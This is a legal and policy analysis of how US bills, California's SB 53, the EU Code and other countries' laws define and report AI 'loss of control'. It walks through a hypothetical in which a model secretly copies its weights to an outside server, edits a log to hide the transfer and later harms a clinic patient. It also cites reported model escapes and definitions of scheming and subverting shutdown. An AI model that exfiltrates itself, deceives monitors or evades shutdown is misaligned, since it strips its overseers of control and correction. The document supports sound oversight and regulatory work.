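Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to let the Department of Energy test the models. Developers who refused could not release their models, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

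Among other things, officials would test how likely a model is to cause a "loss-of-control scenario". Any one of seven things is enough for that. The AI system:

- "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming";
- breaks rules set by its designers or operators;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended;
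- pursues goals other than those they intended;
- "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms"; or
- is unpredictable in some other way that harms humanity.

The senators did not use the word "evade" or cite either summit. They asked for a report on "self-replication capabilities", but that term is closer to the wording of the 2023 White House company commitments than to the ministers' "autonomous replication and adaptation". The only notable phrase the bill shares with the Seoul passage is "human oversight", which is too common to prove reuse.

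The evidence that the bill borrowed from the executive order is much stronger, and most of it is in the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence. Part of the definition concerns AI that could change itself in ways that "circumvent human control or oversight". The order refers to "the evasion of human control or oversight", whereas the ministers at Seoul mentioned only oversight. The definition also covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" certain characteristics, and the order has "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit". Both documents also use a threshold of 10^26 calculations. Three matches with one document are unlikely to be chance, although President Trump had revoked the order eight months earlier.

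The bill also defines "scheming behavior", a term that appears in neither summit text nor the order. It means deceiving human designers or operators, for example by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had published a paper on scheming, which it described as AI agents covertly pursuing misaligned goals while "hiding their true capabilities and objectives". The senators cited no source for the phrase, but the paper, or something that quoted it, is by far the most likely source.

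The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is extremely broad if read literally. It covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator asked for 100, because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its instruction. The definition also treats misalignment as a kind of loss of control, even if the operator can switch the system off at once. Its scope is closer to Bletchley's "issues of control" than to the narrower Seoul passage, and two of the seven items depend on what people "intended". But anyone writing about misalignment needs a word like "intended", so the overlap is weak evidence of the drafters' sources.

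The broad wording does less damage here than it would in most laws, because the senators' bill would fine developers for avoiding the tests, not for having a model that fails one. Testers who counted every overlong answer would still produce useless statistics.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Yona reports in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their models down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Yona writes that its chances of passing are unclear.

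The sponsors' 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also uses the term "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that a model, outside structured testing, pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The draft gives four examples, three of which have close counterparts in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 |
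|---|---|
| "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" | "behaving contrary to the instruction of such developer or operator" |
| "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization" | "altering operational rules or safety restrictions without the authorization" of the developer or operator |
| "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" | "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism" |
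| No equivalent | "attaining without such authorization access to the model weights" |

The two lists use the same defined term and give their three shared examples in the same order, and no earlier text considered here has that sequence. The similarity is easy to see when comparing the lists, but a program looking for long identical strings would probably miss it because the House drafters changed a word or two in every line.

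The House drafters improved the wording they borrowed by treating disobedience to an instruction as an example of loss of control only in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context". This should exclude a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief.

Their fourth example, about the model weights, is the closest any of these bills comes to the ministers' clause on replication. A model normally needs access to its weights before it can copy itself, so the bill would apply one step earlier than the Seoul wording. The bill also specifies whose permission matters, which the ministers did not do. But it does not define "operator", so a thief who runs a stolen model could perhaps claim to be one.

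A loss-of-control scenario is one of four kinds of "covered incident" that companies would have to report within 15 days. The others are:

- *Interference with a shutdown.* The draft covers "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a model. It does not specify who interferes, so an employee who ignores the instruction might count as well as a model that does.
- *Concealment.* The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. This overlaps with deception in the Seoul statement and "deception or obfuscation" in the executive order, but the words are different.
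- *Unintended harm.* The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

The bill resembles the Seoul statement more in purpose than in wording. Ministers wanted to preserve "the capacity for meaningful human oversight", and the bill would make part of that capacity a legal requirement. A company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. California's legislators had considered asking developers whether they could promptly shut down their models, but left the question out.

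The sponsors could have arrived at this wording without reading the Seoul statement. Most of the definition could have come from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A supporter quoted in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office said American law does not guarantee that companies can shut down a system that "slips out of human control".

### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They introduced it on 23 September, and it faces long odds in Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

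Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence partly as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across" a broad range of tasks. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition contains the same nine words. Both texts also include AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant traits, a phrase that goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and most likely reached the summary through a 2025 Senate bill.

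The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits, including the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also names a system's ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

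Three of these traits cover roughly the same subjects as the order's three examples of dangerous tasks: weapons, cyberattacks and evading control by deception. The ministers' passages on severe risks also cover weapons and deception. Lists of AI dangers routinely included these subjects by 2026, so the overlap is weak evidence that either document was the source. The trait of modifying its own functions more clearly resembles the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's phrase "modify or enhance its own functions".

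The first trait is the real novelty, because ministers at Seoul did not mention AI that automates AI research.

This trait also causes the most trouble. As Reason pointed out, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so their bill would apparently outlaw models that companies already use. The ministers' wording on "capability or propensity" is just as broad, but the Seoul statement carried no risk of prison, while violating this bill could lead to up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors could answer that they want to stop advanced development anyway, so covering today's models is not a mistake.

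Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would pause work on AI trained with 10^25 or more calculations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That threshold is a tenth of the one in the executive order and the same as the one in the EU's AI Act, though the match with the Act could be a coincidence because 10^25 is a round number.

| Bill | Overlap with the Seoul statement | Overlap with the executive order | In neither |
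|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | "human oversight" | "human control or oversight"; the formula about easy modification; 10^26 calculations | "loss-of-control scenario"; "scheming behavior"; subverting shutdown |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Deception and acting without approval, in other words | Concealment, in other words | Sabotage of a shutdown instruction; a model's access to its own weights |
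| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Weapons and deception, in other words | Weapons, hacking and deception, in other words; the formula about easy modification, in the sponsors' summary | Automating AI research; a model modifying its own functions |

Shutdown is a concern in all three proposals. Sanders and Casar named "subverting shutdown commands" as a capability that their new agency would have removed. The word "shutdown" does not appear in the Bletchley or Seoul passages on control.

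### What members of Congress quote

Members of Congress do sometimes name their sources. The findings in a U.S. Senate draft of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (2026) quote the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and a later statement in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The accompanying *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) includes the pause letter's question about "loss of control of our civilization", which California's staff had quoted two years earlier. An open letter suits this purpose better than a diplomatic text because it is meant to alarm people.

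Representative Brad Sherman's proposed *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would fund research on how to detect and prevent "self-preservation, self-replication" and similar behaviour in AI systems. His office's announcement of the proposal cited findings in the journal *Nature* about models that deceive and cheat. The term "self-replication" again resembles the company commitments more than the Seoul statement.

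International wording has reached Congress by another route, the OECD's 2019 definition of AI. Congress put matching words into law in 2020, defining AI as technology that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill repeats that definition, and the Kill Switch draft refers to the 2020 law. Congress and California have therefore both been willing to use non-binding international language, in each case to define AI.

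### South Korea

South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit, so its legislature is the most natural place to look for the Seoul wording. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the summit, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026.

Comparing exact wording works badly here, because ministers adopted the statement in English and legislators wrote the law in Korean. A translator could put "evade" into Korean in several ways, so it makes more sense to look for the idea. Neither the Act nor its enforcement decree mentions models that evade oversight, deceive their overseers or copy themselves.

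The nearest provision is Article 32, on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. An escaped model would presumably be such a risk, but the article does not say so. The decree sets the main threshold at 10^26 calculations, the same figure as in the American order.

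Article 34 of the Korean law requires companies to arrange for people to manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring. This is the ordinary human oversight in the Bletchley Declaration's general principles, rather than the Seoul ministers' concern with frontier models that escape oversight. The Korean law keeps the two subjects apart, as governments did at Bletchley, and covers ordinary oversight in much more detail.

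The summit may have influenced Korean institutions instead. South Korea announced plans for an AI safety institute at the time of the summit, and the Act gives such an institute a legal basis. Setting up an institute is a reasonable way to follow up the leaders' statement on safety science, but it didn't require copying the ministers' words.

### Japan

Japan adopted both summit texts and passed its AI promotion law in May 2025. The law has no penalties for AI developers and mostly encourages research and use.

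Its principles do warn that AI developed or used for improper purposes, or in inappropriate ways, could encourage crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. This warning covers misuse, the first half of the Bletchley phrase, but not "unintended issues of control".

Article 13 of Japan's law requires the government to draw up guidelines in keeping with the spirit of international norms. In practice this chiefly means the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started when it led the G7 in 2023, and whose code of conduct mentions "self-replicating" models. Japanese companies may therefore find wording about control in the guidelines, although the law itself contains none. That wording would come from the G7 rather than the Bletchley or Seoul summits, and the guidelines are voluntary.

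### Britain

Britain has not passed a law on frontier AI in the three years since it hosted the Bletchley summit. The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but no government bill followed. The current prime minister wants international agreement on his Manchester Compact first.

Individual members of Parliament have introduced bills on AI. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he introduced three weeks after the summit and again in 2025, does not contain the Bletchley phrase. It would create an AI authority, and its main principles, such as transparency and fairness, follow a government white paper from March 2023. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a newer British bill that would ban superintelligent AI. The concern behind it is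 similar to the one at Bletchley, but that does not show that the bill reuses the summit's wording.

### Other countries

No other national law or bill is known to contain either summit phrase. China accepted the Bletchley text, and its amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, has an article on AI. The article calls for better risk monitoring and stronger supervision but does not mention loss of control.

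The 27 EU countries are a partial exception, because the AI Act, which repeats the Bletchley phrase in a recital, applies in all of them. The absence of the wording from other countries' bills is less certain than its absence from American ones, because an English search would miss any loose translation in a bill written in Portuguese or Swahili.

### Why sign the wording and not legislate it?

The simplest reason is that governments did not call for legislation in the texts. At Bletchley, they said their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A country that relies on guidelines, or does nothing for now, is not breaking its commitments.

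The officials who sign summit texts also usually don't make laws. American officials negotiated both texts, but Congress was free to ignore them, and members who wanted wording could copy it from an American order. This explains the American result better than any objection to the summits does. It explains Britain less well, because a British government with a majority can usually get its bills passed.

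Some governments prefer voluntary rules. Japan is the clearest example, because its legislators could have added duties for developers to its law but chose guidance instead. The usual argument for voluntary rules is that statutes go out of date faster than guidelines. That is a fair objection to putting computing power thresholds in law, but less so to a duty to be able to switch a model off.

Others doubted the evidence. A week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. At Seoul, ministers said they needed more data on evasion of human oversight. Someone with these doubts can sincerely sign a warning and still oppose a law, because a mistaken warning does little harm compared with a mistaken law, which could burden companies for years.

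### Were the texts meant to prepare for law?

There is a good case that the summit statements were meant to lead to legislation. The Bletchley agenda includes "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", and some participants at the summit expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. The thresholds planned at Seoul would have been useful mainly to people writing rules. In February 2024 the British government said that every country would ultimately need AI legislation, once understanding of the risks had matured. On this view, the countries without such laws are late and have not delivered all that they committed to by signing.

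But "policies" need not be laws, and the promise to build them is in the same sentence as the words about national circumstances. Governments could therefore sign it whether they wanted to prepare for legislation or avoid it. The EU did legislate, as the first group hoped. For most of the other signatories, the texts are better described as leaving room for a law than as promising one.

However, the argument about evidence has weakened since 2023, because scores on replication tests have risen and because of the incidents of July 2026. A government can no longer say that evasion is only a theory, though it can still prefer to wait for an international agreement, as Britain does.

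## Would the same incident count under each text?

The same incident would not count under every text. Suppose a model secretly copies itself out of its developer's computers and nobody gets hurt. The case fits both summit texts and the EU's Code of Practice. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required the developer to report it on two grounds. The law as passed requires a report only if the way the model hid the copying shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators narrowed the definition over the summer of 2025, and critics think they went too far.

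### The case

A large AI company uses its newest model to maintain its own software. One night the model copies its weights without permission to a rented server outside the company. It then edits a log so that the transfer looks like a routine backup. An engineer notices three weeks later. The copy has not been used, and the company deletes it the same afternoon.

In this example, the model is powerful enough for all the laws to apply, and the company has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code.

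### The summit texts and the EU Code

Under the Bletchley Declaration, the incident is clearly an "unintended" issue of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The company did not want the copy to exist, and for three weeks it could neither watch it nor switch it off. But the Declaration is not binding, so this has no legal consequences.

Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement fits the incident more closely. Editing the log is deception, and getting the weights out probably meant circumventing a safeguard. The incident is less clearly "autonomous replication and adaptation", because an unused copy has not kept itself running or adapted to anything, but one of these behaviours is enough. The model was able to leave and did so without instructions, which shows capability and propensity. We cannot tell whether the resulting risk is "severe", because governments never published the thresholds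 they planned at Seoul.

The case also fits the EU Code's definition of loss of control, because for three weeks the company could not shut down a copy it did not know about. The definition applies even though the company easily regained control. The escape was probably a serious security breach, so the company would have to report it within five days of learning that the model was involved. The three weeks when the copy was hidden would not count toward those five days.

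### SB 53's four kinds of incident

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer has to report an event only if it is one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" the law lists. The table compares the draft of 8 July 2025, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set it out, with the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

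| Kind of incident | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Law as passed | The escaped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration is enough | Must result in death or bodily injury | Counts in July, not in the law |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | The same, with a revised definition of catastrophic risk | Does not count in either |
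| Loss of control | Must cause death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Must cause death or bodily injury | Probably does not count in July, and does not in the law |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | The same, but it must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Counts in July, and may count in the law |

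*Exfiltration* means moving data out of a system without permission. Neither version specifies who must move the weights, so the first clause covers both theft by a person and a model copying itself.

The loss-of-control clause is narrower than its name suggests. Even in the July draft, losing control of a model counted as an incident only if it caused damage, but the draft set no minimum amount. If the model had charged the server to a company card, a lawyer could have argued that the $40 bill was damage to "rights in money".

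Under the final law, the incident counts only if it meets the deception clause. Editing the log clearly deceived the developer and defeated its monitoring during ordinary work. It is much harder to say whether the edit "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so the developer has to judge whether the edit makes a disaster on that scale materially more likely.

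An engineer might say that the incident shows an increased risk, because a model that has copied itself out unnoticed once could do so again with a plan. The company's lawyer might reply that the copy did nothing, that the model cannot hurt 50 people, and that deleting the copy ended the matter. The engineer's argument is stronger than the lawyer's only if the model is good at hacking. But the law does not set a baseline for "increased", and the company is the first to judge its own model.

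The state could still learn of the escape in other ways. Large developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the summary could easily leave out a single incident. A safety employee could also go to the Attorney General if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

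The enacted law contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The one in the chapter on whistleblowers also covers exfiltration that causes damage to property. The difference looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and it has little effect because that chapter uses the definition only to determine which employees it protects.

### If it happened in a test

Now suppose the company's testers staged the incident. They set up a fake server, told the model it was about to be replaced, and watched what it did.

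The summit texts would still be relevant, because ministers at Seoul wanted more evidence about models that evade oversight, and tests are a good way to get it. But if the testers had told the model to copy itself, the model would arguably have had permission, and the result would show capability but not propensity. A signatory of the EU Code would compare the result with its own risk tiers.

Both versions of SB 53 exempt deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The July draft had no such exemption for exfiltration, but copying weights to a server that the testers provided is hardly unauthorized. The July amendments would have covered some test results in another way, by adding a fifth kind of incident in which a model crosses its developer's own threshold for evading control.

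The exemption is sensible, because without it the companies that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report. But it covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If a model unexpectedly lies to its developer and breaks out during a test of hacking skill, the exemption does not apply. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that got out in July 2026 did so during tests, and a developer in that position could not claim the exemption merely because a test was under way. Even so, the developer would have to report the deception only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

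### If somebody is hurt

In another version, the copy starts running. It takes over computers at a clinic to get more processing power, and a patient receives the wrong dose and is ill for a week.

The injury makes no difference under the summit texts, which set no threshold of harm. It matters a great deal under SB 53 as passed, because the exfiltration has now resulted in bodily injury, and the loss-of-control clause probably applies too. A single minor injury is enough for either clause, far below the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk.

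The company would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company would have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, which limits its use as an early warning. If the engineer finds the copy an hour before it is likely to shut down a ventilator, the exfiltration is not an incident, because it has not injured anyone yet. Only the deception clause could start the 24 hours, and it would not apply if the model copied itself out without hiding anything.

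### If the damage passes $1 billion

Finally, suppose the copy hurts nobody but wipes the records of thousands of businesses, causing $1.2 billion in damage. Under the final law, the exfiltration and loss-of-control clauses still do not apply, because neither mentions property. The catastrophic-harm clause applies, because the damage is over $1 billion and the model had evaded its developer's control. Damage to intangible property such as data counts, but a fall in the company's share price does not.

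If the damage is only $900 million, the catastrophic-harm clause no longer applies. The deception clause probably would, because the company could hardly deny after that much damage that the risk had increased. If a model openly ignored its operators and caused the same damage without deceiving or injuring anyone, the event would not be a critical safety incident on a plain reading.

The July draft would have covered the incident because it counted any property damage from loss of control. The incident's later exclusion is probably the oddest result of the summer's edits. There may be good reasons not to collect reports about a $40 server bill, but they do not apply to a $900 million loss.

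### From a phrase to a legal test

| | Summit texts | EU Code of Practice | SB 53, 8 July draft | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability or event | A risk at Bletchley; capability or propensity at Seoul | Risks assessed in advance; serious incidents reported | Events, with a capability threshold added by amendment | Events |
| Whose control | Not specified | People's, in general | The developer's or user's, for evasion | The same |
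| Harm needed | None | None for a serious breach in which a model copies its weights out | None for exfiltration or deception | Death or injury for exfiltration and loss of control |
| Tests | Not mentioned | Required | Exempt for deception, if designed to elicit it | The same |
| Duty | None | Assess and reduce the risk; report this kind of breach in 5 days | Report to the Attorney General in 15 days | Report to the Office of Emergency Services in 15 days, with a 24-hour rule for imminent danger |
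| Penalty | None | None in the Code itself; fines under the AI Act | Not specified; up to $10 million by amendment | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

Somebody writing a reporting duty has to fill in most of these cells, which diplomats could leave empty, because a company has to know which event triggers the duty, when the deadline is and what happens if the company misses it. Filling in the cells inevitably excludes cases that the vaguer phrase covered.

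SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to the control of the "frontier developer or user", but its loss-of-control clause does not specify whose control has to fail. If a stolen model obeys the thief, only the developer has lost control. The exfiltration clause covers the case anyway if the model then injures someone, so the gap rarely matters. It could matter when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company never controlled the copies that other people run.

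If the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, a model that hides its escape also delays the report. If the developer never discovers the escape, the duty to report never begins. The remedy has to come from better monitoring, not a shorter deadline, and SB 53 leaves monitoring mainly to each company's own safety framework.

Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trained a big enough model and did not report a fatal escape would be breaking the law without risking that penalty. A large developer can be penalized for failing to report an escape, but if it reports on time, it pays nothing for the escape itself unless it also broke its own safety framework or misled the public.

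### What researchers mean by loss of control

The law's difficulties partly reflect a lack of agreement among researchers. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no common one. They warned that with a loose definition, people may "cry wolf" over minor malfunctions until nobody takes the subject seriously, and that without a clear definition, people may also miss a real early warning.

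Stix and colleagues thought that the EU Code's definition already covered ordinary events, such as a coding system wiping a company's production database after being told not to change anything. The user could not "reliably direct" the system, so people had arguably lost control in the Code's sense. The International AI Safety Report's stricter definition excludes both this incident and the copy that our company deleted in an afternoon, because people could easily regain control.

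They proposed three degrees of loss of control instead of a single line:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

To draw the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the cost. They put the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from an American government assessment of national risks. That is close to the $1 billion in SB 53, so California's definition of catastrophic risk begins roughly where deviation ends.

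The escaped copy would be a deviation, since it cost almost nothing and was easy to delete. That label describes the damage fairly but is a poor guide to how worried the company should be. Although the scale is meant to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, the researchers used the same cost estimate for both. A copy that did no damage but that nobody could delete would therefore be hard to place, even though a regulator would want that kind of early warning. The researchers' 12 scenarios also include no example of a deviation, since even the least expensive would cost about $30 billion.

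RAND's definition handles the harmless escape better. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes oversight failing to constrain an AI system, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Because of the word "potentially", an event can qualify before anyone dies, as it can under SB 53's deception clause.

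Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most people who discuss loss of control never explain what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop in which people sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. In our case the loop failed at the first step. The company had staff who could have deleted the copy in minutes, but they didn't know it existed because the log had been edited.

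They also argue that control always depends on who has it and at what level. The company lost control of one copy of one model, but it did not lose control of its business, and humanity did not lose control of anything. Drafters could usefully check whether their wording specifies both who has control and at what level. The Bletchley phrase specifies neither. But the researchers' definition would make a very poor reporting rule. They themselves say that situations in which people could lose control in their sense "have existed for a long time", and a company could hardly report every goal it failed to reach.

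### Did California narrow the definition too far?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September 2025 that some kinds of incident now counted only if they "actually result in harm". Its staff listed this among the changes made to answer opponents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* similarly attributed weaker employee protections to bargaining with industry in the final weeks.

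Critics mostly complain that the law sets too high a bar. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called its definition of an incident "both unprecedented and a high bar". According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, companies need not act on a risk from a released model "until after harm has already occurred". That is slightly overstated, because the deception clause requires no harm and a large developer must follow its own safety framework, which may require it to act sooner. But the claim is accurate for a model that escapes without deceiving anyone.

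The critics' best evidence comes from the report that Governor Newsom commissioned. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July, the experts praised reporting systems in other fields for collecting "medical complications, equipment malfunctions, near misses, and other unforeseen hazards". A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not. Aviation regulators, for example, learn from near-collisions without waiting for a crash. The escaped copy is a near miss, and the final law may not cover it.

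Industry groups objected to the July wording. In a letter that summer, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and pointed out that a developer cannot report what happens to an open model on somebody else's computers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, feared investigations based on "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quoted an analyst writing for a trade group, who complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm".

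The July clauses were broad. An employee who opened a file of weights after her permission had expired would have caused a critical safety incident, because unauthorized access was enough. A coding agent that hid a failed test from its developer's monitoring would arguably have caused one too. A company running thousands of agents might have had several such incidents in a single morning, and a serious report could have been lost among the others.

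The worry about investigations is weaker, because a developer would mainly have been punished for failing to report, and under the July amendments its reports would have been exempt from public records requests. The final law has the same exemption. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* raised the opposite concern, that the public might never see the reports.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defended the law for addressing "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". It also argued that the reporting rules would give policymakers the information they need to improve the law. The second argument is hard to reconcile with requiring an injury before an incident counts. If a model has copied itself out of a company and hidden the evidence, the risk is no longer hypothetical, and few reports would be more useful to someone revising a law on loss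 of control.

Legislators could require reports of incidents that were evidence of increased risk, without covering every incident or waiting for an injury. New York's text of June 2025 would have applied this test to escaped weights, and Illinois's SB 3261 took a similar approach to loss of control. California applied nearly the same test to deception but not to exfiltration. Using it for both would have excluded the employee with the expired permission and covered a dangerous model that escaped without editing a log.

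Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of the incidents it reviews. The summaries may show how often AI models injure people or deceive their developers in dangerous ways, but they will not show how often a model escapes control without causing harm.
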